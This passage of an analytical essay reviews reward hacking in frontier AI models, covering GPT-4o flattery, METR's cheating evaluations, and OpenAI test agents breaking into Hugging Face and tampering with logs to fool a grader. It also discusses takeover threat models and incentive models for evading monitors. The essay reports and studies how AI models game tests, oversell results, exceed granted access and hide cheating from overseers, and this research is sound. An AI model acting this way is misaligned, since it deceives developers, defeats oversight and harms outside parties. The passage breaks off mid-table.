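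## Observations of frontier models in training, testing and use

Most of those experiments began with a flaw the researchers had chosen, so they don't show how often flaws turn up in ordinary training or how often commercial models exploit them. The evidence on those questions comes from developers, outside testers and users. Rogero collected much of it for MIRI in September 2026. MIRI has argued for years that rewards go wrong, so it had a reason to pick striking cases, but many of them come from the developers' own accounts.

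### Flattery and goblins

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version praised bad plans, agreed with users' doubts and encouraged their anger. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The following week, the company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

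Some invented numbers show how that can happen. Suppose the total reward is the main reward plus w times the user rating. An honest answer gets 3 from the main reward and 1 from users, while a flattering answer gets 2 and 3. At w = 0.4 the honest answer scores higher, 3.4 to 3.2. At w = 0.6 the flattering answer scores higher, 3.8 to 3.6, although neither answer has changed.

The ratings recorded what users liked at the time, which is the kind of systematic error that Yudkowsky describes in item 20. OpenAI had also tried the update on a small share of users, who seemed to like it. But that trial measured approval, much as the new reward did, so it was unlikely to expose the fault. Some of the company's expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

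A year later, OpenAI explained why several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. According to Rogero, the company traced the habit to a reward model it had built to give the AI a "Nerdy" personality. The reward model scored answers that mentioned mischievous creatures higher than similar answers that didn't, so training produced models that mentioned them. OpenAI then used those models' answers to train later models, which did the same.

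The goblins were easy to notice because the word is rare. A reward model with a slight preference for confident answers could have spread that preference in the same way without anyone noticing. The explanations for both episodes come from OpenAI, and outsiders can't check them because they would have to train the same model without the suspect reward.

### Cheating on tests

Language models sometimes cheat knowingly, unlike the boat in CoastRunners, which found its lagoon by trial and error. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, a 2025 forum post, collects early cases. In one, the evaluation group METR asked OpenAI's o1-preview to speed up a program that fine-tunes a language model. After several failures, o1-preview made the program copy an existing model and add random noise to its weights to simulate the training. In another, during a training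 run at OpenAI, a coding model hit an error in a software library and wrote a dummy version of the library. It then replaced 19 other files with dummies until every test passed.

METR tested OpenAI's o3 before its release in April 2025 and found some attempt at reward hacking in 1% to 2% of all attempts at two sets of tasks. In June it reported on whether instructions could prevent cheating, using a case in which the model cheated 80% of the time. Rogero reproduces the results:

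| Instruction added to the task | Attempts with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods that the task's designer probably intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| Take no shortcuts, because Alzheimer's researchers will rely on the work | 70% |

The differences between the rows may mean little. If each figure came from 20 attempts, for example, 80% and 95% would differ by three attempts. The finding that no wording brought the rate below 70% is more reliable. Unlike Ozer and Nti's more successful instruction, none of METR's wordings offered the model an acceptable way to fail.

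A smaller test from the same month, *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs*, also found that o3 cheated most, often even when told not to. It used another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as the judge.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 covered February and March of that year. Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* describes two of its cases. An internal OpenAI model ignored an instruction to use particular software, then inserted code to erase evidence of how it had reached its answer. An Anthropic agent cheated although its instructions ruled out cheating and workarounds. Still, METR's researchers saw no reason for alarm yet. Their report also contains one of the highest cheating rates on record. According to Rogero, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of a benchmark called MirrorCode, using elaborate methods to steal the grading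 rubric.

In March 2026 Anthropic reported on the same model's attempts at BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions that require long web searches. In some attempts, the model worked out which benchmark it was taking and searched for the answer key online. It recovered the answers twice and failed 16 times.

In June, Cursor, which sells an AI coding tool, had an AI model audit 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at SWE-bench Pro, a programming benchmark. The auditor judged that 63% of the successful attempts had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. This is less clearly wrong than tampering with a grader, since a programmer who found a published fix for a bug would normally use it. But it means that a benchmark intended to measure problem-solving measures searching instead.

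### How cheating distorts a measurement

METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same supporting software. METR counts a model as cheating if it raises its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol added code to its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

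METR was trying to estimate Sol's time horizon. This is the length of task, in hours of work for a human expert, at which a model succeeds half the time. The answer depended on what METR did with the cheating attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
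| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure and 70% if it counts as success. Excluding the four cheating attempts gives 50%, but if the model cheats mostly on tasks it can't solve, this removes mostly hard tasks from the sample. In Sol's case, excluding cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

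METR considered none of the three numbers a robust measurement. It relied on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other models. R&D World reports that OpenAI also acknowledges in its GPT-5.6 documentation that the model cheated and fabricated research results. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its evaluation. It says it changed no conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

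### Cheating in users' own projects

A model might behave worse in a benchmark than in ordinary work, because benchmarks are unusually hard and have an obvious score to maximise. The research organisation Transluce examined transcripts of real coding sessions in August 2026. It looked for overselling (false claims that a task had succeeded) and monitor evasion (attempts to weaken the processes that check the work). Rogero reports high rates of both, with flagrant or highly consequential cases in nearly 2% of sessions. At that rate, a programmer who ran ten sessions a day would encounter such a case about once per working week.

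Overselling is harder to judge than stealing an answer key, because a model that misreads a test result may report success in good faith. Still, these sessions had real users and no benchmark score, so the problem also occurs outside testing.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face first announced an intrusion by an AI agent of unknown origin and reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) identified its own models as the source.

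OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a specified flaw in a program to retrieve secret data. To measure the models' full hacking ability, the company had switched off the filters that normally block such work. It had also tried to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet. The agents bypassed both restrictions, and between 11 and 13 July they gained access to parts of Hugging Face's production systems.

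OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate on its premises for six days. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), draws on about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged. About 1,200 agents used an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

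Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could complete as instructed. OpenAI says in a later technical report that no model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

OpenAI's first statement described the attack on Hugging Face as an attempt to steal the test solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how a grader worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a way to generate the correct answer to any task. But they had read the paper on ExploitGym and believed that this grader would check their transcripts and reject any answer they had not reached by the intended route. OpenAI was not using such a grader, so the agents could have had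 a perfect score by submitting the answers they already had.

The agents knew that they were exceeding their instructions. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out of it, but this was rare. Over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board quickly joined in. At least 20% of the agents in the transcripts showed interest in tampering with the record of their own actions, and about 7% did so in small trials. When they gave a reason, it was to fool the automated grader rather than people.

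The investigators could not read everything themselves, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse most of the transcripts, although Sol had taken part in the attack. They warn that it made mistakes and often adopted the attackers' point of view. The numbers of agents and messages are more reliable than the classifications of motive. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, but the investigators state that, apart from the redactions they point out, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

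### What training had rewarded

Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI not to examine how the behaviour arose in training, so the evidence on that comes from OpenAI itself. OpenAI's technical report describes a search of old training records for similar behaviour. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It got into the place where the original was stored and copied it exactly. The reward function gave the copy a high score, and training reinforced what the agent had done.

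In another task, an agent had to publish a post that showed a particular update time, but the website gave it no way to set the time. The agent took control of the machine and changed the time, and again it earned a reward. Both cases are real versions of the sorting example, though the second task had no honest solution. Every successful attempt at it broke the rules, so the reward could reinforce only rule-breaking.

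OpenAI found that cheating became more common over the training runs that led to the research model. Probing of systems outside the task also became more common in the one run for which OpenAI gives a trend. Agents had also begun leaving one another messages during training in May. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same in the run that OpenAI checked, but serious cases, such as passing on data, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks the habit grew out of training with an official collaboration tool, and that rewarding the habit probably made agents more likely to think of the message board in July.

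This is the most direct evidence so far that flawed rewards in commercial training contributed to a serious incident, but it is not experimental, because OpenAI does not compare the model with one that never earned those rewards. A model that was simply becoming better at hacking would also have found more unauthorised routes as training went on. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has suggested a test in which investigators would search the training data for similar incidents, then remove parts of the data and see whether the behaviour changed.

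OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that required impossible tasks, very long runs and messages from other agents. In preliminary experiments, giving the models the instructions and software from its commercial coding product cut their tendency to attack outside systems to less than 1% of the original rate. This suggests ordinary users face a much smaller risk. But the tendency returns when those instructions are missing, so developers can't use this result to judge what training has taught the model.

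### Whether more capable models cheat more

Cheating has clearly become more elaborate. Few models in 2024 could have found a hidden answer key, let alone broken into another company's servers. But studies disagree on whether better models cheat more often. According to Rogero, Cursor found that they generally do, except among OpenAI's GPT models. On the ImpossibleBench benchmark, better models also generally cheated more, except among Claude models. On another benchmark, SpecBench, more capable models did less reward hacking.

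These findings need not conflict. A model mostly has reason to cheat when it can't solve the task honestly, and a better model gets stuck less often but finds more ways out when it does. The cheating rate is then the share of tasks on which the model gets stuck, multiplied by the chance that it cheats when stuck. In this invented example, the weaker model cheats on 20% of the tasks it can't solve and the stronger model on 80%:

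| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks it can't solve | 60% | 10% |
| Cheating rate on easy tasks | 12% | 8% |
| Hard tasks it can't solve | 95% | 60% |
| Cheating rate on hard tasks | 19% | 48% |

The stronger model cheats less on the easy tasks and far more on the hard ones. Similarly, in Kunvar Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, models that didn't cheat on the standard tasks sometimes did on harder versions. If this pattern is general, a low cheating rate on today's benchmarks is poor evidence of how later models will behave on the harder work people give them.

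Developers' choices in training also seem to matter. In the small test from June 2025, Claude Opus 4 cheated less than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Ozer and Nti found a sharp difference between the Claude models and the rest. Both results make a simple trend with capability less likely.

Measured cheating rates also depend on how accurately the judge identifies cheating. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, missed several cheats by an agent it built to write faster code for graphics processors. Outside researchers found them only after the company had published its results. A judge can also mistake honest attempts for cheating. Suppose a model cheats in 2% of 1,000 attempts, and an AI judge catches every case but also wrongly flags 5% of the honest attempts. It will flag 20 cheats and 49 honest attempts, and report a rate of nearly 7%. Errors of that size would far exceed the rate METR found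 for o3, but they could not produce the 80% it found for Claude Opus 4.6.

Most of these figures describe models released before autumn 2026. METR later evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 in September and carried out another round of risk assessments from August to October, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

### Motives for cheating

The agents that attacked Hugging Face went to great lengths to satisfy a grader that did not exist, though they believed it did. This looks like reward-seeking and resembles what Højmark and colleagues saw when they changed o3's beliefs about its grader. An agent that simply wanted to complete its task would have had less reason to fake a pass after concluding that the task was impossible.

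But Wijk and colleagues also found agents that risked failing their own tasks to gather information for other agents. An agent that cared only about its own score would not normally do this. Some believed they had already spoiled their chances, and one reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Others wrote about altruism or fairness towards their peers. The agents may have cared about the group's success, or followed a habit of cooperation that training with other agents had rewarded.

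The agents' written reasoning is a useful but incomplete guide. In Thaman's benchmark, 72% of cheating episodes included an explicit rationale, which often presented the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. A model could write such a rationale because it believed it or because similar phrases had accompanied success in training. Højmark and colleagues' method might reveal more, but outside investigators could not try it on the main model in the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI had deactivated the model and restricted access to it.

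METR took some comfort from how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved. It reasoned that if OpenAI's monitoring could catch cheating and concealment, it would probably also catch worse behavior, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR would be more worried by a later model with far fewer of these faults, because training might have taught it to avoid detection. Tests before release can't rule that out, so METR wants deep access to developers' internal systems.

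## Whether flawed rewards are central to AI risk

The agents that broke into Hugging Face did damage, but it fell far short of the loss of human control that Yudkowsky and others fear. People who call flawed rewards central to that danger may mean that a flawed reward is enough to cause a catastrophe, that no catastrophe would happen without one, or that flawed rewards account for most of the risk.

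Something can cause most cases of a disease without being sufficient or necessary for it. Smoking accounts for most cases of lung cancer, but most smokers never get the disease, and some people who have never smoked do.

To estimate how much of AI risk comes from flawed rewards, we would have to ask how much risk would remain if every reward were accurate. Suppose AI systems have a 10% chance of taking over, and accurate rewards would cut it to 6%. Flawed rewards would then account for 40% of the risk. These numbers are invented and nobody has reliable ones, but the question is still useful because several well-known accounts of how AI could cause disaster would apply even if rewards were perfect.

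Hardly anyone claims that AI is dangerous only if its rewards are flawed. A terrorist could use a perfectly obedient AI to design a virus, and a system trained on an accurate reward could still learn the wrong goal, as the CoinRun agent did. The serious disagreement is about whether flawed rewards are enough to make AI dangerous, and how much of the risk they explain.

### A single critical try

Yudkowsky's case rests more on the need to succeed on the first critical try than on how badly a reward is flawed. In item 3 of the MIRI list, he attributes "practically all of the real lethality" to this need. The first critical try is the first time people run an AI intelligent enough to kill everyone if its goals are wrong. Developers can learn a lot from weaker systems beforehand, but if that try fails, they won't survive to correct the mistake.

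Suppose success depends on ten separate decisions about training, and developers have a 90% chance of getting each one right. They have about a 35% chance of getting all ten right the first time. If a failure only ruins a training run, they can find the faulty decision, change it and try again. If a failure kills everyone, they can't try again, so their chance of success stays at about 35%. Yudkowsky thinks that people with unlimited retries would need at most a hundred years to work out which ideas succeed.

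He gives two reasons why developers can't simply practise on weak systems until they are ready. Other companies and countries will catch up, so waiting only helps for a limited time. And some problems may not appear in weak systems. An AI has little reason to fake good behaviour, for example, until it is clever enough to fool its developers and gain from it. Researchers could try to provoke such problems early, but they would have to foresee all of them.

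On Yudkowsky's account, a flawed reward is enough to cause catastrophe only in a system capable of pursuing it to the end, a condition that the theorem by Marklund and colleagues also requires. A flawed reward isn't necessary for catastrophe, because he expects even an exact reward to instil the wrong goal. He attributes most of the risk to the lack of a second chance, which would make almost any serious mistake fatal, whether or not it was in the reward.

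### Steering by what people can measure

Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* (2019) describes a failure that requires no critical moment, in which society hands more and more decisions to AI systems trained on measurable goals. These systems become very good at persuading voters or reducing reported crime, but are worse at helping voters work out what is true or making streets safer, because those results are harder to score.

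Suppose a city has 1,000 burglaries a year and victims report 600 of them. A system that prevents half the burglaries cuts reports to 300. A system that prevents none, but makes reporting so tedious that half of those 600 victims give up, also cuts reports to 300. Today the city can detect the difference by surveying residents about crimes they didn't report. Christiano worries that each such fix gives the systems another number to improve, and that people would gradually lose the ability to tell whether life was getting better, because they would learn about the world through systems trained to satisfy them.

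In this version of the argument, flawed rewards are enough by themselves, because no system has to seek power or plan to deceive anyone. But the outcome is a slow loss of control, which some people treat as a different problem. In *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith (2025) sets this slow loss of control aside to focus on AI agents that seize power violently and obviously.

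The gradual story also gives people more opportunity to correct mistakes than Yudkowsky's does. Societies already rely on flawed measures such as exam results and quarterly profits, and they revise some of them. The gradual story ends badly only if AI systems exploit such measures faster than people can notice the problem and replace the measures.

The second half of Christiano's essay describes something closer to a takeover. Training tries out many policies, and some may score well because they want influence and have learned that high scores lead to it. These systems could cooperate for years, then stop during a war or other crisis, when switching them off would be too dangerous.

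### From rewarded deception to power

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes in more detail how training could produce systems that seek power. It begins with ordinary reward hacking. In one early experiment, raters trained a simulated robot to grab a ball by rewarding clips in which it appeared to succeed. The robot learned to place its claw between the camera and the ball, which looked to the raters like a grasp.

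A careful supervisor can catch a model exploiting a flaw in its reward, but this becomes harder once the model has what Ajeya Cotra called situational awareness, the ability to use knowledge of its own circumstances, including how people train it and what its supervisors look for. Such a model could behave well most of the time and exploit a flaw only when it expected nobody to notice. If supervisors penalise the cases they find, the model may become honest or may become more careful to avoid detection, and they will have trouble telling which has happened.

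The next step in the argument is that a habit can become a goal. If raters make the same mistake across many tasks, training keeps reinforcing any behavior that exploits it. A model rewarded for work that only looks good might develop the goal of making people believe it has behaved well. Ngo and colleagues expect capable models to apply their goals far beyond the tasks they trained on, much as an early OpenAI model that learned to follow instructions in English also followed them in French.

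Almost any large, long-term goal is easier to achieve with money, allies and the freedom to keep operating. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, illustrates it with the remark "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". A power-seeking model would have a reason to score well in training, because high scores would make people trust it and make training less likely to change its goals. The reward would then keep strengthening the goals that made the model dangerous.

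Cotra's own essay, also from 2022, describes a similar scenario in which a company trains one model on many kinds of tasks using human feedback. Wherever the raters are mistaken, a model that does whatever earns the most reward outscores a strictly honest one, so training favours the reward-seeking model. That model would stay obedient as long as people controlled its reward, but obedience would no longer be its best option once it could take control itself.

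Ngo and colleagues do not treat flawed rewards as necessary for AI risk. Acquiring resources helps with many real tasks, so training could lead a model to pursue resources for their own sake even if every reward were accurate. They do not treat flawed rewards as sufficient either, because the process leading to harm could stop at any later step.

The evidence is much stronger for the early steps than for the late ones. Models certainly exploit flaws, some of them knowingly. Højmark and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made o3 increasingly responsive to what it believed its grader wanted. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) looked for the same effect in Olmo 3, comparing the model before and after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, and did not find it. This was one person's course project on one model, so it doesn't overturn the original finding, but it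 suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce this tendency. There is still little direct evidence that models develop broad goals that lead them to seek power over people. The agents at Hugging Face took access that nobody had given them, but apparently to satisfy a grader and not to serve any long-term plan.

### When breaking a rule pays

In *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (December 2026), Baum argues that attacks like the one on Hugging Face result from training that focuses on reward. Baum considers an agent that receives a reward for completing its mission and a penalty whenever an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule.

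A simplified example with invented numbers shows the incentive. Completing the task earns 1 point. Honest work succeeds 30% of the time, while breaking the rule succeeds 90% of the time. The monitor catches 20% of violations, and each one it catches costs 2 points:

honest work: 0.3 × 1 = 0.3

violation: 0.9 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.5

Training will therefore favour the violation, although the penalty is twice the reward. The developers could fix this by catching more than 30% of violations or by raising the penalty above 3 points. At a detection rate of 40%, a violation would earn only 0.1 points on average. But training also reinforces the violations that escape the monitor. If the model learned to avoid half of the detections, the rate would fall back to 20% and training would favour violations again.

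The difficulty of the task matters as much as the monitor. If honest work succeeded 80% of the time, it would be clearly better than breaking the rule. If the task could not be done honestly, the monitor would have to catch 45% of violations just to make breaking the rule no better than giving up.

Baum argues that under these conditions, training can teach an agent to treat a safety rule as an obstacle to get round rather than as evidence of what its developers want. It can also favour motivated reasoning, in which the agent finds reasons for whatever conclusion earns reward. This can happen even if the reasoning itself isn't rewarded, because when a violation is rewarded, training also reinforces the reasoning that led to it.

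Some experiments fit this. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) reports training several models in ways that pulled them away from a written constitution. A language model rated their reasoning from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated), and motivated reasoning increased during training on every task. The cheating models in Ozer and Nti's experiment often reasoned similarly, calling the faulty tests "the source of truth" or deciding that the ban on cheating was only for "the normal case".

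Baum argues that ordinary safety training may not remove the problem, because an agent that can tell safety training from task training could learn to follow the rules only during safety training. A better monitor would help, but it would start a contest that people might have to win every time. Baum's standard for a safe method is that more training should make a system safer.

The argument accounts for why rewards might teach rule-breaking without anyone intending it, but it accounts less well for what else a model learns from being rewarded for breaking rules. Anthropic's experiments with permission to cheat showed that the same rewarded cheating can lead to wider misconduct or stay fairly contained, depending on how the model understands it. Baum's warning of catastrophe also depends on AI systems becoming capable enough to cause major harm.

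In September, Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern neural network research, offered a similar explanation in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* as a set of hypotheses. Reinforcement learning produces systems that search for actions likely to achieve their goals, and larger systems trained for longer search better. The misbehaviour could therefore become more severe as abilities grow, unless developers change how they train the most advanced models. Bengio thinks they can do so, which makes flawed rewards a major but avoidable cause of the danger.

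### Christiano's warning

Christiano now expects the danger much sooner than the gradual story might suggest. He opened the Hinton Lectures, a public series in Toronto, in November 2026 by saying that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. According to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would decide what happens on Earth, and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as one person trying to stop the US military. Christiano puts the odds at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

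In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano put the risk for the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers proceed at full speed. He also gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year at that pace. If nearly all of the risk comes from superintelligence, these estimates imply that a superintelligence built that quickly would have a more than 30% chance of taking over.

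Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, connects the warning to rewards. In Field's paraphrase, Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer who hosts the lectures, regard RLHF as a temporary fix because it trains AI to get a high score, not to help people. Christiano's example came from a UK AI Security Institute safety evaluation in which a Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, to complete a challenge. When the software's maintainer resisted, the agent created a fake user to argue that the code was reasonable. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports a claim from a later lecture that AI systems can detect when people are testing them and already adjust their behavior to what the evaluator seems to want.

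But flawed rewards are only part of what worries Christiano. According to Patel's summary, he thinks that fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models. Beyond that, he gives no single current approach a better than even chance of keeping a superintelligence under control. He also worries that a laboratory that slowed down might have its models stolen, and that neither companies nor governments could recognise in time that things were going wrong. On this view, today's flaws matter mostly as a sign that the present method will stop working at some point, perhaps soon. His probabilities are expert judgements rather than measurements, and the fifty-fifty estimate assumes that nobody slows down.

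### Whether the case for doom can be tested

Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu founded Mechanize, which builds training tasks for AI, so they have a commercial interest in this debate. In an essay on Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, they object that the book's theory makes no prediction anyone could check before it was too late. They add that millions of people use AI every day in situations its training never covered, and hardly anyone has caught a model plotting to kill everyone. The book's defenders answer that a model trained to seem friendly would seem friendly whatever its goals were.

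Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu think this answer could justify suspicion of anybody. A coworker who brings in homemade cookies might be planning to poison the office, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence. The three also dispute the book's examples of alien behaviour, which include blackmail, flattery and cheating on coding tasks. People do all of these things, so the examples might equally show that AI has picked up human drives.

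S.K., who republished the essay with comments, replies that no current model could defeat people or survive without them, so even a model that wanted to take over would gain nothing by trying. S.K. is also not much reassured by human drives, given what people have done to one another.

The first reply is reasonable, but it supports part of the complaint, because it implies that good behaviour by today's models is very weak evidence either way. The complaint seems stronger against the prediction of extinction than against the claim about rewards. People who said that training would teach systems to exploit flawed rewards made a prediction that experiments could have refuted, and the experiments mostly supported it. This evidence also weakens the cookie example, since coworkers almost never poison anyone, whereas AI agents have a long record of faking results to get a high score. That record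 is a reason to distrust the agents' reports, but it is much weaker evidence that they would kill.

The essay's other main objection is to the idea that there will be only one critical try at making AI safe. Cars and aircraft became safer because engineers built them, watched them fail and improved them, and Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu see no sharp line that would prevent this with AI. They point to Microsoft, which no one could easily shut down but which couldn't take over the world either. They expect AI systems to pass through a similar middle range, where they can resist control in some circumstances but not others, and people can learn from what goes wrong. OpenAI's language models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 through this kind of gradual correction.

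Yudkowsky and Soares had answered a version of this by comparing AIs to dragons. They argued that if people tried to enslave young dragons, it would hardly matter how slowly the dragons grew, because they would all turn on their owners once mature. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu reply, correctly, that dragons don't exist and so provide no evidence about whether slow growth helps. But the two sides still disagree about whether gradual progress would let people correct AI along the way. That works only if the failures of moderately capable AIs resemble the later, fatal ones, and if this intermediate stage lasts long enough for people to respond. If Christiano is right about the pace, it might last only a year or so.

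### Why AI might be easy to control

In *AI is easy to control* (2023), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1%. They note that developers can read and change every weight in a model, run it as many times as they like, and study its behaviour at little cost. Parents and governments have no such access to human brains, yet most people grow up to be reasonably decent. They also argue that moral judgements appear throughout the text that models learn from and are fairly simple to learn, so a model should learn them before it becomes dangerous.

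Access to a model's weights is of limited use while nobody can read a goal in them. The training algorithm adjusts the weights to raise whatever score it is given, even a flawed one. Steven Byrnes replied to Belrose and Pope that their argument would no longer apply if developers trained powerful AI in a substantially different way from the language models of the time. Training has already moved partly in that direction, with much more reinforcement learning on long tasks. The argument from human writing still has some force, because every current language model is first trained on such writing.

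In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), Carlsmith questioned a different step in the argument. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to leave an AI with a tangle of strange drives, and think a world arranged to satisfy those drives would have no people in it. Carlsmith replies that a safe AI has to turn down opportunities to seize power, but doesn't have to share human values. Quite alien motives could lead it to turn them down, provided they still do so in the situations it actually meets. Carlsmith accepts that this is still a hard standard to meet, since developers can't safely test an AI with a real opportunity to take over.

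If Carlsmith is right, some flaws in a reward matter far more than others. A reward that overvalues long answers or mentions of goblins may skew how a model writes without making the model dangerous. But rewarding agents for getting around restrictions weakens the disposition that safety depends on, and OpenAI found rewards of this kind in its own training records.

The journalist Kelsey Piper agrees with about half of the 2025 book. In The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, she accepts that a superintelligence with long-term goals could destroy humanity, and compares humans planning to contain one to five-year-olds planning to steal cookies. But she finds that the book depends on two premises it barely defends. One is that nobody can build a superintelligence that answers questions well without having long-term goals of its own. The other is that waiting for clearer warnings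 makes no sense.

Piper was unsure both before and after reading the book whether developers could shape what an AI wants. Training fails in some ways, but it can also produce very reliable behaviour, such as a model answering 4 every time it is given 2 + 2. Yudkowsky argues against waiting by comparing AI to a plane with an even chance of crashing, which its operators should ground before they investigate. Piper does not think the book proves that the odds are close to that. She still concludes that no company should be allowed to build a superintelligence, partly because companies are deliberately building agents that act on their own, which makes the argument's missing premise about long-term goals less reassuring.

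### Repairing rewards along the way

A more modest optimistic view is that developers notice flawed rewards and fix them. OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering version of GPT-4o within three days. Ozer and Nti stopped five models from cheating by adding one instruction. On this view, a flawed reward is an engineering fault like any other, and the important question is how quickly people find it.

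How they repair it matters too. Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, compares several remedies in a simple model. An agent can cheat openly, or it can pay an extra cost to hide the cheating. Suppose a successful task earns 1 point, honest work costs 0.2 in effort, cheating costs 0.05, and hiding it costs another 0.1. Supervisors detect 90% of open cheating but only 20% of hidden cheating. With these invented numbers, Hochberg's formulas give the following payoffs:

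| What the agent does | No penalty | Detected cheats lose their reward | Cheating never earns a reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works honestly on a task it can solve | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Gives up on a task it can't solve | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cheats openly | 0.95 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| Cheats and hides it | 0.85 | 0.65 | −0.15 |

Without a penalty for detected cheating, an agent earns the most reward on every task by cheating openly. With the penalty, it does best by working honestly on tasks it can solve, so a developer who tested it only on those would think the problem was fixed. On tasks it can't solve, it does best by cheating and hiding it. Developers can remove the incentive to cheat on both kinds of task by correcting the tests or the grader so that cheating no longer passes, but they have to know about the cheat first.

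Developers could also reward the agent for reporting that it can't complete a task. In this example, that reward would have to be more than 0.65 to make reporting a better option than hidden cheating. As hidden cheating gets harder to detect, the reward for reporting has to get closer to the full reward, and eventually the agent would do better by declaring solvable tasks impossible than by solving them.

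So the optimists are right that flawed rewards can be repaired, often with little effort. The danger is in repairs that reduce the number of violations people see without reducing the number that happen. Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning had that effect.

### Misuse and competition

Others think that most of the danger comes from people misusing AI, not from flawed rewards. An AI that did exactly what its users wanted would be more useful to a dictator or a terrorist than one that misunderstood them, so accurate rewards would not reduce this risk and might increase it.

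Competition is harder to separate from rewards. A company racing its rivals has less time to check a grader and more reason to release a model that its own testers doubt. Christiano's fear that a cautious laboratory would lose its advantage is also an argument about competition. But rushing is harmful partly because it leaves flaws in place. If a rushed company released a system trained with a bad reward and that system caused a disaster, removing either the rush or the flaw might have prevented it, so it makes little sense to ask which of the two caused most of the risk.

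### What AI researchers think

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey of published AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. One set of questions began with Russell's version of the problem, that a very capable AI will carry out a request to the letter even when the person wanted something else. Of those who answered, 41% called this a very important problem and another 13% called it one of the most important in the field. Compared with other problems in AI, 36% thought it harder and 21% much harder, but respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today.

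That is a narrow majority for both importance and difficulty, and it concerns the first stage of the argument much more than the last. The same survey asked which traits at least some leading AI systems would have in 2043. About 82% thought it likely or very likely that at least some would find unexpected ways to achieve goals. Taking actions to gain power was the only one of the eleven traits that the typical respondent gave less than an even chance.

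The researchers also worried about other harms. When asked about eleven possible harms over the next thirty years, 86% said that false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. The figure was 73% both for dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses and for authoritarian rulers using it to control their populations. None of the five harms that drew the most concern involved an AI pursuing the wrong goal. However, the answers don't show whether respondents rated a harm highly because they thought it likely or because they thought it terrible.

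It is tempting to use the survey to work out how much of the risk comes from loss of control. The answers make that impossible:

| Cause of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | Median estimate | Mean estimate |
|---|---|---|
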